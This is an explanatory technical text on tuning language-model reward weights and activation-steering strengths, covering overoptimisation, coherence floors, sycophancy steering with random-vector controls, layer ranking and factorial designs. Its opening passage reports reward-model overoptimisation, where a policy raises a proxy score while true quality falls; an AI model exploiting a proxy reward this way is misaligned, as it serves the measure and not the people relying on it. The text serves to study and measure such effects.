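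Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the data for smaller proxy models, against which they optimised a language model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far its outputs have shifted. For picking the best of n responses by proxy score, the gold score followed

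R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The second peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. The gold score rises higher when the proxy is trained on more preferences or has more parameters. Collecting more preference data for the reward model can therefore help, but scoring more selection questions with the same reward model can't.

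A developer can tell noise from a bad metric by scoring the winning setting again. If its score drops on new questions with the same scorer, noise had inflated it. If the score holds up there but drops when the outputs are graded by people or against a reliable answer key, the metric is wrong. Visual checks by people have limits too. In the robot study, human ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with benchmark scores on simple object handling, but only 0.26 on the humanoid tasks, where success can depend on quantities such as speed that are hard to judge by eye.

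Total training reward is the wrong metric for comparing weights, because each setting computes it differently. If a developer doubles the length weight, the total can rise without any change in the responses. Comparing settings requires a common score that doesn't depend on the weights being tested.

A reward function can also have the wrong optimum before any training. Only 14 of the 30 experts in Booth and colleagues' study submitted a function that encoded the task in every layout. One faulty function gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most experts had ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order, without considering how rewards add up over time.

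### Exploring weights with fewer training runs

With a weighted sum, a developer can save each response's component scores and recompute its total for any weights without training. The developer can then rule out weights that rank bad responses above good ones. Muslimani and colleagues tested such a check with 11 practitioners, who tuned the eight Lunar Lander weights by hand to match an expert's preferences between recorded landings. All 11 saw the landings' total rewards, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a version of Kendall's tau that measures how well the rewards agree with the expert's choices.

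Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of trials for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that didn't. The difference was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and each average has a standard error of almost 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants still changed the weights more than 40 times on average. The check also covers only behaviour already recorded, and training on the new weights may produce different behaviour.

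Developers can also apply the weights when choosing between responses. The model generates, say, 16 answers to each question, and a program returns the one with the highest weighted total. Developers can then test a thousand sets of weights on the same answers by recomputing the totals. However, this method can't produce an answer the model wouldn't already give, so the best weights for selection may not be the best for training.

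Rewarded soups, introduced by Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) in *Rewarded Soups*, need only one training run per component. The developer trains a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward and then averages the parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₖθₖ

The coefficients λ add up to 1. With three components, averaging models takes three training runs instead of the 25 in a five-by-five grid. The developer can then test as many averages as the evaluation budget allows. In the paper's experiments, the averaged models came close to models trained directly on weighted sums.

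The method is exact if each reward falls off quadratically around its own best parameters θᵢ, with the same curvature for all rewards. The best parameters for a sum of rewards with weights wᵢ are then the average of the θᵢ with the same weights. If each reward's curvature is instead scaled by its own factor hᵢ, the correct interpolation coefficients are proportional to wᵢhᵢ, so good interpolation coefficients are not necessarily good reward weights. Averaging can also fail if training moves the copies too far apart. Components such as brevity are also poor targets on their own, because a model trained only to be brief may learn to give empty answers.

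Two later methods vary this approach. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the specialised models' next-token probabilities instead of their parameters, which requires running every specialist during generation. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) still averages sets of parameters according to the desired weights in its main variants, but trains the sets jointly on many weightings instead of separately on single rewards.

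Language models can also suggest weights. In Language to Rewards, one of the methods in the robot study, a language model turns a user's instruction into weights for predefined reward terms. Another method, CARD, writes one reward function per round and, before training, checks whether it ranks recorded successes above recorded failures. CARD used about a tenth of the training steps of the other methods and performed worse, though by less than the difference in training would suggest. These results come from robot control, so they don't show how well language models choose reward weights for training other language models.

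## Choosing steering strengths

Testing a steering strength takes much less compute than testing a reward weight. But only a narrow range of strengths is useful, and that range shifts when the developer changes the layer, the model or the vector.

### How behaviour changes with strength

A weak push leaves most answers unchanged. As the strength rises, the trait appears in more of them, until the text starts to break down. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts from theory that the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve, and finds this shape in models steered towards depression, joy and evil. A simple curve of this kind is

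p(α) = 1/(1 + exp(−a − bα))

Here a sets the unsteered probability and b the steepness. If 5% of unsteered answers show the trait and b is 1, the share rises to 13% at a strength of 1, 51% at 3 and 89% at 5.

Trait scores eventually stop rising with steering strength because the text becomes too damaged. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question declined throughout. Scores for personality traits peaked lower and fell earlier than those for personas such as a pirate, and scores for a few formatting habits kept improving at higher strengths.

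Text can become incoherent between two neighbouring strengths on a coarse grid. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steers Qwen3.5-27B at layers 0 to 15 at once. At a strength of 3, only 20% of responses scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence, and at 5 only 1% did. Because the steering is applied at 16 layers, a strength of 3 perturbs the model much more than it would at a single layer.

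The best layers to steer also differ between models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, steered seven models on 20 behavioural patterns, such as being organised or taking financial risks. The models chose between two options, and a vector's effect was the share of choices for one option at a positive strength minus the share at a negative strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average effect on five of the patterns was 0.82 to 0.89 around layers 8 to 12, but below 0.30 after layer 14. Steering had the largest effect about a quarter of the way through the Llama models and between 41% and 51% of the way through the Qwen and Gemma models.

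A strength tuned for one vector may not even suit a new version of the same vector. In a test on a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors built from more examples tolerated higher ones. This may be partly because averaging over more examples removes noise and makes the vector shorter, so the same α gives a smaller push. A developer who rebuilds a vector with more data should tune the strength again.

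### What one unit of strength means

The push has a length of |α| × ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector. Its effect depends partly on how this compares with the length of the activation it changes, ‖h‖. The relative strength is

η = |α| × ‖v‖/‖h‖

Suppose one model has activations of length 50 and a steering vector of length 5, while another has activations of length 400 and a steering vector of length 20. At α = 3, the added vector is 30% as long as the activations in the first model and 15% as long in the second.

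Real differences can be larger. In one experiment, Subbiah and colleagues rescaled their vectors to length 1 and set α to twice the average original length. This gave an α of 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, but 4 and 8 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the original vectors were about seven times as long in Qwen. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), the sycophancy study described below, also used vectors of length 1, with strengths of up to 5,000 in Gemma 2 27B and up to 500 in Qwen 3 32B.

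Developers can avoid this confusion by defining α as a fraction of the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this separately for each token:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

When α is scaled by the activation's length, an α of 0.1 adds a push one tenth as long as the activation in any layer or model. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead scales by the average length of activations from texts without the trait, so every token gets the same push. The choice matters most in models whose activations vary a lot in length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds much more of this variation in Gemma models than in most Llama and Qwen models. A developer who already has a sweep in raw units can keep it and also report η, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does.

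A relative strength of 1 is usually far too high. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model whose activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, using steering vectors with lengths of 33 to 59, so an ordinary α of 1 corresponds to a relative strength of about 0.14. A developer who switched to relative units but kept the grid of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 would probably get broken text at every setting.

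Equal relative strengths make the pushes similar in size, but the pushes may still have very different effects, which the developer has to measure in each model.

### Coherence floors

Most tuning procedures require a minimum level of coherence, because otherwise a setting that produces broken text can get the highest score. Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, at a strength of 10. In one example, the model repeated the same question over and over. The judge gave this answer 0 out of 2 for fluency but +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5.

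A floor can apply to the average score or to the share of acceptable answers. Subbiah and colleagues require an average of 75, while earlier work commonly required 50. But an average can hide failures. If 80% of answers score 95 and the rest score 0, the average is 76 and the setting passes. In their tests on free text, Hundia and colleagues require at least 29 of 32 answers to be reasonably fluent. With so few answers, a setting that breaks 10% of the time still passes in about 60% of screens. They report that most of their settings broke either very few answers or a large majority, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered.

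Choosing the steering strength that produces the strongest trait while keeping output quality above a floor tends to select a strength close to the point of collapse. A change in the prompts may then be enough to cause collapse, which is another reason to leave a margin above the floor.

Coherence floors also make it hard to compare two vectors, because one may produce much more coherent text than the other. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at the same coherence. It runs a binary search over strengths from 0 to 10, moving to the upper half of the range if text at the midpoint is more coherent than the target and to the lower half otherwise. Ten rounds narrow the range to less than 0.01. The method then interpolates the trait score at the target coherence. The search works if coherence falls steadily as strength rises, but a noisy coherence score near the target can send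 it into the wrong half.

### Five tuning questions and a new task

Subbiah and colleagues built vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhyming or using emojis, and tuned each one in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

1. Try strengths 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20, with five randomly chosen questions for each combination.
2. Keep the combination with the highest average trait score among those that meet the coherence floor.
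3. Try strengths within 0.5 of the winner, in steps of 0.1, at the same layer.
4. Keep the best of these under the same rule.

The search stops early if a setting reaches a trait score of 90 and meets the coherence floor.

Five questions are too few for the fine search. If trait scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over five has a standard error of 9 points. Average scores at strengths 0.1 apart probably differ by much less. If the 11 strengths in the fine search were equally good and shared half of their error variance, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average. Five questions are also too few to check reliably whether a strength meets the coherence floor. After tuning, some vectors still produced incoherent text, possibly because no setting had met the floor or because one had met it by luck.

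The vectors' effectiveness varied widely between styles. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most effective in both models. Rhymes, screenplays, tweets and conditional expressions were among the ten least effective. The test used the same kind of short questions as the tuning, so the vectors would probably be less effective on other prompts.

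Subbiah and colleagues then applied the tuned vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person writing and headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger in both. The two tasks had no styles in common, so the difference between summaries and emails may partly reflect the styles themselves.

The change in score has several possible causes:

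tuning score − score on the new task = inflation from selection + effect of the new task + effect of the new judge

GPT-4.1-mini scored the tuning outputs from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of selection, the new task and the new judge. Selection inflates the tuning score, so it can explain some of the losses, but it doesn't easily explain the gain in tweet style in both models. That gain suggests that the new task or judge also had an effect.

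A developer could separate the causes of a drop in score with a few extra measurements. Suppose a vector scores 85 in tuning, 77 on new questions of the same kind and 55 on summaries, all with the same judge. Selection accounts for about 8 points of the loss and the new task for 22. If retuning the strength on one set of summaries raises the score on another set to 65, 10 of the 22 points came from using the wrong strength. The other 12 may come from the vector itself, or from a task that leaves less room for the style.

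The choice of layers 16 and 20 may also have limited the results. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that steering the same Llama model after layer 14 gave little control. They tested choices between two options rather than writing style, so the best layers for style may differ, but a wider search would have been worthwhile.

Steering can transfer well under other conditions. Liu, Liu and colleagues built vectors from prompts in which the model decides what it would do itself, then applied those vectors to other kinds of prompt, keeping the layer and two strengths fixed. The average effect was 80 percentage points on the original kind of prompt, 72 to 74 when the model gave advice, and 67 when it carried out a task. The scoring method stayed the same throughout, so a change of judge can't explain the drop.

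### Separate tuning questions and random vectors

Kelkar and colleagues separated tuning from testing more carefully. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is right. They compared a targeted vector, derived from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, with vectors for roles such as Skeptic. Earlier researchers had built these role vectors without any sycophancy data.

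The evaluation used 300 philosophy questions, each in both answer orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. The sycophancy score is

ln p(answer that agrees with the user) − ln p(other answer)

A positive score means that the model prefers to agree. The procedure had five steps:

1. Split the questions in half, keeping both versions of each question together.
2. On the tuning half, test each vector at eight strengths, four positive and four negative. Test ten random vectors of the same length at the same strengths.
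3. Choose the strength at which the vector's average score differs most from the random average in the expected direction.
4. Repeat the choice with five random seeds and lock the most common result.
5. Measure the effect at the locked strength on three test sets of 150 questions.

The table shows changes from the unsteered model. The rate is the percentage of questions on which the model chose the agreeing answer, and its changes are in percentage points.

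| Vector | Gemma, score | Gemma, rate | Qwen, score | Qwen, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors lowered the score by 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. All four vectors had statistically significant effects on all three test sets, after a correction for testing several vectors. It helps to record both the score and how many answers change, because a model can become less inclined to agree and still agree. In Qwen, the Judge vector lowered the score almost as much as the Skeptic vector did but changed far fewer answers.

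The random vectors show how much of the effect any vector of that size would produce. In Gemma, the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen, they were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond it, and random vectors produced 39% of the roles' average effect. At the targeted vector's strength, random vectors produced 56% of its effect. Without this control, a developer would attribute the whole effect to the vectors' directions, when part of it comes from disturbing the model.

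Ten random vectors give only a rough comparison. If a vector were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten. With 99 random vectors, that chance falls to 1%. The random vectors also need the same strength as the vector under test. In a separate check on Qwen, Kelkar and colleagues ran a random vector at ten times the roles' strength and got only repetitive text, which is little evidence about the roles.

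Each seed's tuning and test questions were separate, but 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test set (12 to 15%) also appeared in another seed's tuning set. Kelkar and colleagues disclose this overlap but haven't measured its effect, which is probably small. If tuning inflated the effect on the tuning questions, a test set with 15% reused questions would inherit at most about 15% of that inflation. The screen also compared only eight widely spaced strengths, so it was less likely than a fine grid to select a strength that scored well by chance.

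The choice of vectors to report could matter more. The main results leave out four of the 11 vectors tested in each model, though an appendix reports them. Two of these, Scientist and Contrarian, are also critical roles. Both reduced sycophancy, but in Qwen only with a negative strength, which steers away from the role. Including them lowers the roles' share of the targeted effect from 68% to 59% in Gemma and from 98% to 92% in Qwen.

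The tuning rule also did not require a minimum level of coherence. For a Pacifist vector in Qwen, it selected a strength of 500, at which the model repeated a single phrase. Kelkar and colleagues excluded that result, but a coherence minimum during tuning would have ruled out that strength.

### Ranking layers before the sweep

Hundia and colleagues reduce the number of settings before scoring any steered output. They rank layers by d′ (d-prime), which measures how well activations with and without the trait separate along the steering vector. Calculating d′ uses only the training activations the developer already collected to build the vector.

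At each layer, let m be the midpoint between the average activation with the trait and the average without it. Each training activation a gets a position along the steering vector v:

x = 2(a − m)·v/‖v‖²

The scaling puts the average with the trait at +1 and the average without it at −1. If the positions in the two groups have variances s₊² and s₋², then

d′ = 2/√((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

With a standard deviation of 0.65 in both groups, d′ is about 3.1 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

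In the running example, testing only the layer with the highest d′ cuts the 110 settings to 5, and testing the top three layers leaves 15. The developer still chooses the strength by accuracy on the selection questions and, when testing three layers, chooses the layer the same way.

Hundia and colleagues tried this on five behaviours in three models. On multiple-choice questions, the top layer achieved a median of 83% of the full sweep's improvement over the unsteered model, and the top three achieved 97%. The median losses in accuracy were 4 and 2 percentage points. Some losses were much larger:

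| Model and behaviour | Unsteered | Top layer | Top three | Full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, short-sightedness | 24% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma, hallucination | 32% | 72% | 76% | 96% |
| Llama, hallucination | 36% | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Llama, sycophancy | 86% | 82% | 82% | 88% |

Each accuracy comes from 50 test questions, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points. The difference between 82% and 88% is three questions. The 20-point loss for hallucination in Gemma is much harder to explain by chance, and it occurred despite a high d′ for that behaviour. The medians over 15 cases are better evidence than any one row, but there are too few behaviours and models to show how the method would perform on others.

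The full sweep and the top three layers have different test scores in 34 of the 60 multiple-choice and free-text comparisons. Surprisingly, the full sweep is ahead in all 34, sometimes by only a point or two. If the choices depended only on separate selection questions, as the paper describes, noise should occasionally have put the top three layers ahead. If test scores did influence the choice of layers, the full sweep's results are inflated and d′ loses less than the comparison suggests.

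In free text, a vector built from activations averaged over the whole response achieved a median of 89% of the full improvement with the top layer alone and 100% with the top three. A vector built from only the last token of the response achieved 33% and 90%.

Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.05). This is consistent with the results for d′, because Bas and Novak compared different behaviours at one layer, while d′ is used to rank layers for one behaviour. Their measure also didn't divide the difference by the spread within each group, as d′ does.

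Shortening the list with d′ also reduces the winner's curse, because d′ uses none of the selection scores. If all settings were equally good and their errors independent, the winning score on 50 questions would on average be 16 points too high with 110 settings, 11 with 15, and 8 with 5. The developer can also test the remaining settings on more questions. With the full sweep's 5,500 answers, each of 15 settings could be tested on about 366 questions, which would reduce the standard error from 6.5 to 2.4 points.

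### What else to record

A sweep that measures only the target trait can select a strength that also produces the trait where it is unwanted. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, steered models to ask for clarification, or to list several answers, when a question about an image was ambiguous. In one model, a prompt alone produced clarifying questions in 44% of ambiguous cases, and adding steering raised this to 92%. But the steered models also responded this way to clear questions, and on average they handled only 59% of all inputs appropriately. The researchers tuned the strength only on ambiguous questions, so they couldn't detect this problem during tuning. Using a classifier to determine when to encourage or suppress the behaviour raised the figure to 77%.

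Developers should therefore also test inputs on which the behaviour ought to stay the same. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steer models to follow supplied documents that they would otherwise ignore. They also test examples that the models already answered correctly.

The trait score can also miss a change in an unrelated behaviour. Liu, Liu and colleagues steered a model towards being less organised and asked what it would do with six bags of groceries. Under two different vectors, it chose to leave the food in the bags. It explained under one that it preferred to improvise, while under the other it said it wasn't in the mood to unpack and dismissed the consequences. A multiple-choice score counts both answers as successes, although the second vector also made the model careless. Reading some of the free-text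 answers can reveal such changes, and a judge can then score them across the sweep.

Some signs of damage are easy to measure automatically. Riedler and colleagues count an answer as broken if any sequence of four tokens occurs at least eight times. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also tracks response length, how far steering moves the activations, and cross-entropy, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. Under uniform steering, cross-entropy rose at high strengths as the judge's coherence scores fell, but responses didn't get longer, so measuring length alone would not have revealed the problem.

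Steering can increase mistakes even when the text stays coherent, so developers need to test general ability separately. Kelkar and colleagues checked Qwen's answers to 16 true and false factual claims. With the Skeptic and Judge vectors, all 16 answers contained the right fact, as they did without steering. A test this small can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a small loss, and the study included no broader test. On a 1,000-question test with an answer key, if steering changes whether the model is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 1 percentage point, so a loss of 2 or 3 points would usually be visible.

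Running every test at all 110 settings would take a lot of compute. A developer can measure the trait, coherence and repetition at every setting, then test general ability, unrelated behaviours and random vectors only for the few settings that pass this first screen. If the leading setting fails one of these later tests, the developer can try a lower strength at the same layer, since side effects usually shrink as the strength is reduced.

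## Interactions that one-at-a-time tests miss

A developer can tune reward weights or steering strengths one at a time if the effect of each doesn't depend on the values of the others. If it does, the quantities interact. A one-at-a-time test can't reveal an interaction because it varies a single quantity and leaves the others at their defaults.

Suppose a developer can change two quantities, A and B. Let M00 be the score with both at their defaults, M10 the score with only A changed, M01 the score with only B changed, and M11 the score with both changed. A's effect is M10 − M00 if B stays at its default and M11 − M01 if B changes. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

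interaction = (M11 − M01) − (M10 − M00) = M11 − M10 − M01 + M00

If the interaction is zero, the effects of the two changes add up. If it is positive, the combined effect is better than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is negative, the combined effect is worse.

### A reward weight that helps one algorithm and harms another

Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters to call software tools for Spanish-speaking users. Such models often pick the right tool but fill in the details in English, for example by ordering "gluten-free bread" for a user who asked for it in Spanish. To discourage this, the researchers multiplied the reward by a weight only on the tokens that make up these details. They tried the weight with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare several responses to the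 same prompt. The table shows how often the details were in the right language, in percent.

| Algorithm | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.04 | 77.74 | +3.70 |
| PPO | 71.08 | 50.81 | −20.27 |

The interaction is 50.81 − 77.74 − 71.08 + 74.04 ≈ −24 points, and −20 points for the share of fully correct tool calls. A developer who tested the weight only with GRPO would keep the value of 3 and then lose 20 points by using it with PPO. The average change over the two algorithms, −8.3 points, is wrong for both.

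Each score comes from the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that did best on the validation data, so a PPO run that collapsed late in training would get a higher score than its final model would. Sampling of test questions gives the interaction a standard error of only 5 to 6 points, but the paper reports no error bars, and a single failed PPO run could have produced most of the effect.

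The size of the interaction is also uncertain for other reasons. A second table gives 58.4% fully correct calls for what looks like the same PPO run with a weight of 1, compared with 45.4% here. The two algorithms' scores may also come from different test sets. With a weight of 1, GRPO's score of 55.32% is 130 out of 235 calls and PPO's 45.40% is 168 out of 370, and these totals fit the paper's two test splits.

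Chauhan and colleagues attribute the drop to PPO normalising rewards over the whole training batch, whereas GRPO normalises them within each group. This is plausible, but the algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of normalisation. In Booth and colleagues' gridworld, some reward functions did well with one learning algorithm and badly with another, which is also an interaction.

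### How tuning one quantity at a time gets stuck

Suppose a developer chooses between two layers and two steering strengths, with these made-up true accuracies:

| | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 70% | 64% |
| Layer 12 | 66% | 78% |

The developer starts at layer 20 with a strength of 2, which gives 70% accuracy. Raising the strength lowers accuracy to 64%, so they go back to 2. Switching to layer 12 lowers it to 66%, so they go back to layer 20. They keep the original settings, although making both changes together would give 78%. Testing on more questions wouldn't reveal this, because each change does lower accuracy on its own.

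If the single changes have effects a and b, making both has the effect

a + b + interaction

One-at-a-time tuning misses the improvement if each change alone lowers the score (a and b are both negative) and the interaction is larger than the two losses combined. Here the losses are 6 and 4 points, and the interaction is 78 − 66 − 64 + 70 = 18 points.

The result also depends on the starting point and the order of the tests. A developer who starts at layer 12 with a strength of 2 and tests the strength first reaches 78%. If they test the layer first, they move to layer 20 and get stuck at 70%.

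Many interactions don't affect which setting a developer chooses. Suppose the higher steering strength helps at both layers, by 2 points at one and 12 at the other. A developer who tunes strength and layer one at a time still finds the best setting, as long as they retest the layers after changing the strength.

### When the average hides opposite effects

A quantity that the developer tunes can also interact with the type of question. Suppose a steering vector makes a model ask for clarification more often, which helps with ambiguous requests but, as Riedler and colleagues found, does harm with clear ones:

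| Requests | Handled well without steering | Handled well with steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Clear | 80% | 60% | −20 |
| Equal mix | 65% | 65% | 0 |

In a screen with equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous requests, the average change is zero, so steering appears to do nothing. If 80% of real requests are ambiguous, steering raises the average score by 12 points, but if only 20% are, it lowers the average by 12. The developer can detect these opposite effects by scoring each type separately, which requires no extra answers.

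### Full and fractional factorial designs

A factorial design varies several quantities together in planned combinations. In a full factorial with two levels per quantity, the developer tests every combination, which takes 4 settings for two quantities, 16 for four and 4,096 for twelve. If −1 stands for the low level and +1 for the high one, the main effect of A is

(average score where A = +1) − (average score where A = −1)

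To estimate the interaction between A and B, the developer multiplies their levels in each setting, then subtracts the average result where the product is −1 from the average where it is +1. With only two quantities, this equals half the difference of differences.

Factorial designs are efficient because every run contributes to the estimate of every effect. In an eight-run design, each main effect compares the average of four runs with the average of the other four. To estimate the effects of four quantities with the same precision using one-at-a-time tests, a developer needs four runs of the default and four of each of the four changed settings, or 20 in total. Running the default more often and the changed settings less often reduces this to 18.

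A fractional factorial includes only some of the combinations. To build half of the 16-run design for four quantities, the developer lists all eight combinations of A, B and C, and sets D to their product:

| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | AB | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + |
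| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

The last two columns are identical, so these runs can't separate the interaction between A and B from the one between C and D. The developer can only estimate their sum. Statisticians call such effects confounded. The design confounds

- each main effect with the interaction of the other three quantities (A with BCD, B with ACD, C with ABD, D with ABC)
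- the two-way interactions in pairs (AB with CD, AC with BD, AD with BC)
- the four-way interaction with the overall average.

This design has resolution IV because the shortest product that has the same sign in every run, ABCD, has four letters. It separates main effects from each other and from all two-way interactions, but it confounds two-way interactions with one another. In a resolution III design, such as four runs for three quantities with C = AB, a two-way interaction can look like a main effect. A resolution V design separates all main effects and two-way interactions from each other, and takes 16 runs for five quantities.

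A developer who finds a large value for AB + CD can complete the full factorial by running the other eight combinations, in which D is the opposite of ABC.

### Eight settings of a simulator agent

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used this eight-run design. They studied a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, as it wrote input files for scientific simulators. They tested four add-ons:

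- R, a search tool for the simulator's documentation and examples
- S, an automatic check that keeps the agent from finishing with invalid files
- X, the same check as a tool that the agent may call while working
- M, a page of notes that is always part of the agent's instructions.

Testing R and S one at a time would miss a benefit that appears only when they are combined. The table shows average scores over three runs on 17 tasks for GEOS, a simulator of underground processes. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's files match a reference.

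| Add-ons | Score | Add-ons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.910 | X, M | 0.921 |
| R, M | 0.885 | R, X | 0.893 |
| S, M | 0.919 | S, X | 0.917 |
| R, S | 0.857 | R, S, X, M | 0.885 |

The main effects are −0.037 for R, +0.011 for X, +0.008 for M and −0.008 for S. The same eight scores give −0.010 for the interactions RS + XM, +0.007 for RX + SM and +0.002 for RM + SX. Each of these seven estimates has a standard error of about 0.009, based on the spread between repeated runs. The only clear effect is that the search tool lowered the score.

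Ho and colleagues also ran a ninth setting, with S, X and M but not R. If there are no interactions, the main effects predict a score of 0.923 for it. The measured score was 0.911, and the difference is within the noise. Checking the assumption that effects add up in this way takes only one extra run.

The results don't rule out interactions. S and X run the same check, so one should add little when the other is already on, which would make their interaction, SX, negative. But the design confounds SX with RM, the interaction between the search tool and the notes, so a positive RM could cancel it.

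On OpenFOAM, a fluid-flow simulator, the same design gave a very different result. The final check S raised the score by 0.168, while the other main effects were below 0.01 and the largest pairwise interaction was −0.017. The value of an add-on therefore depends on the simulator, which is itself an interaction between the two. However, each setting had only one run, over 30 tasks.

A third test, on the molecular simulator LAMMPS, did not use a balanced design. All five settings that had any add-on included the notes. With one of the two language models, Ho and colleagues report the largest effect for the notes, +2.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is the average lead of those five settings over the bare agent, so it includes whatever the other add-ons contributed.

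### Why interactions need more data

Suppose the four scores in a two-by-two design have independent errors, each with a standard error of e. A main effect is the difference between two averages of two scores each, so its standard error is also e. The difference of differences adds and subtracts all four scores without averaging, so its standard error is 2e. A developer needs four times as many runs or questions to measure it as precisely as a main effect.

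With 50 questions per setting and accuracies near 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points for the main effect and 13 points for the interaction. To detect a true main effect of 10 points in 80% of tests at the 5% level, the developer needs about 165 questions per setting. To detect an interaction of 10 points, they need about 660. Using the same questions for all settings lowers both requirements, but the interaction still needs about four times as many questions as the main effect.

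Running enough tests is harder for reward weights. If scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, detecting a main effect of 1 point takes about 4 runs per setting, or 16 in total. Detecting an interaction of 1 point takes more than 60 runs in total. An interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many runs to detect as the main effect.

A screen can include all the right combinations and still miss an important interaction. In a small design, "no significant interaction" often means only that the noise was large.

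### Sparsity and heredity

Fractional designs rely on assumptions about which effects exist. Sparsity is the assumption that only a few quantities matter, and strong heredity is the assumption that two quantities can interact only if each has a main effect. Fifteen quantities have 105 possible two-way interactions, but if only five have main effects, strong heredity leaves 10 to consider.

Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, build both assumptions into a method that chooses each run based on the results so far. Their statistical model is

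score = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + noise

where each xᵢ is −1 or +1. Under the model's prior, most of the effects β are close to zero, and an interaction can be large only if both of its quantities are active. A neural network learns from simulated experiments which combination to test next. After the last run, the method gives the probability that each quantity matters and a range for the size of its effect.

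In simulations based on published experiments, the method did at least as well as the best Bayesian design that fixes all runs in advance. Its advantage was largest when there were few runs relative to the number of quantities. The simulations don't show how well it would work for reward weights.

The heredity assumption fails when effects cancel. If a higher strength adds 10 points at one layer and removes 10 at another, its main effect is zero, so a method that assumes strong heredity excludes the interaction between strength and layer. The same method would have included the interaction between the token weight and the training algorithm, because both have large main effects (−8.3 points for the weight and −14.9 for using PPO instead of GRPO).

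If sparsity fails, confounded effects can cancel out. In the eight-run design, an AB interaction of +6 points and a CD interaction of −6 points add up to zero. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments*, argue that sparsity is hard to justify for websites and apps, where many subtle interactions may matter. They cite a case study of an online retailer in which a large share of concurrent tests interacted significantly. Ignoring these interactions often made a change look better than it was, and the sign of a measured effect could reverse when the other tests changed.

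One alternative method assumes that a few hidden patterns explain the whole table of combinations. It tests some combinations, predicts the rest, drops weak levels of each quantity and compares the remaining combinations directly. In a test on 1,680 product bundles built from shopping data, it beat standard methods that treat every bundle as unrelated, especially when the number of tests was small and the data were noisy. The method is designed to find a good combination rather than to estimate every interaction, which is usually also the goal when tuning a model.

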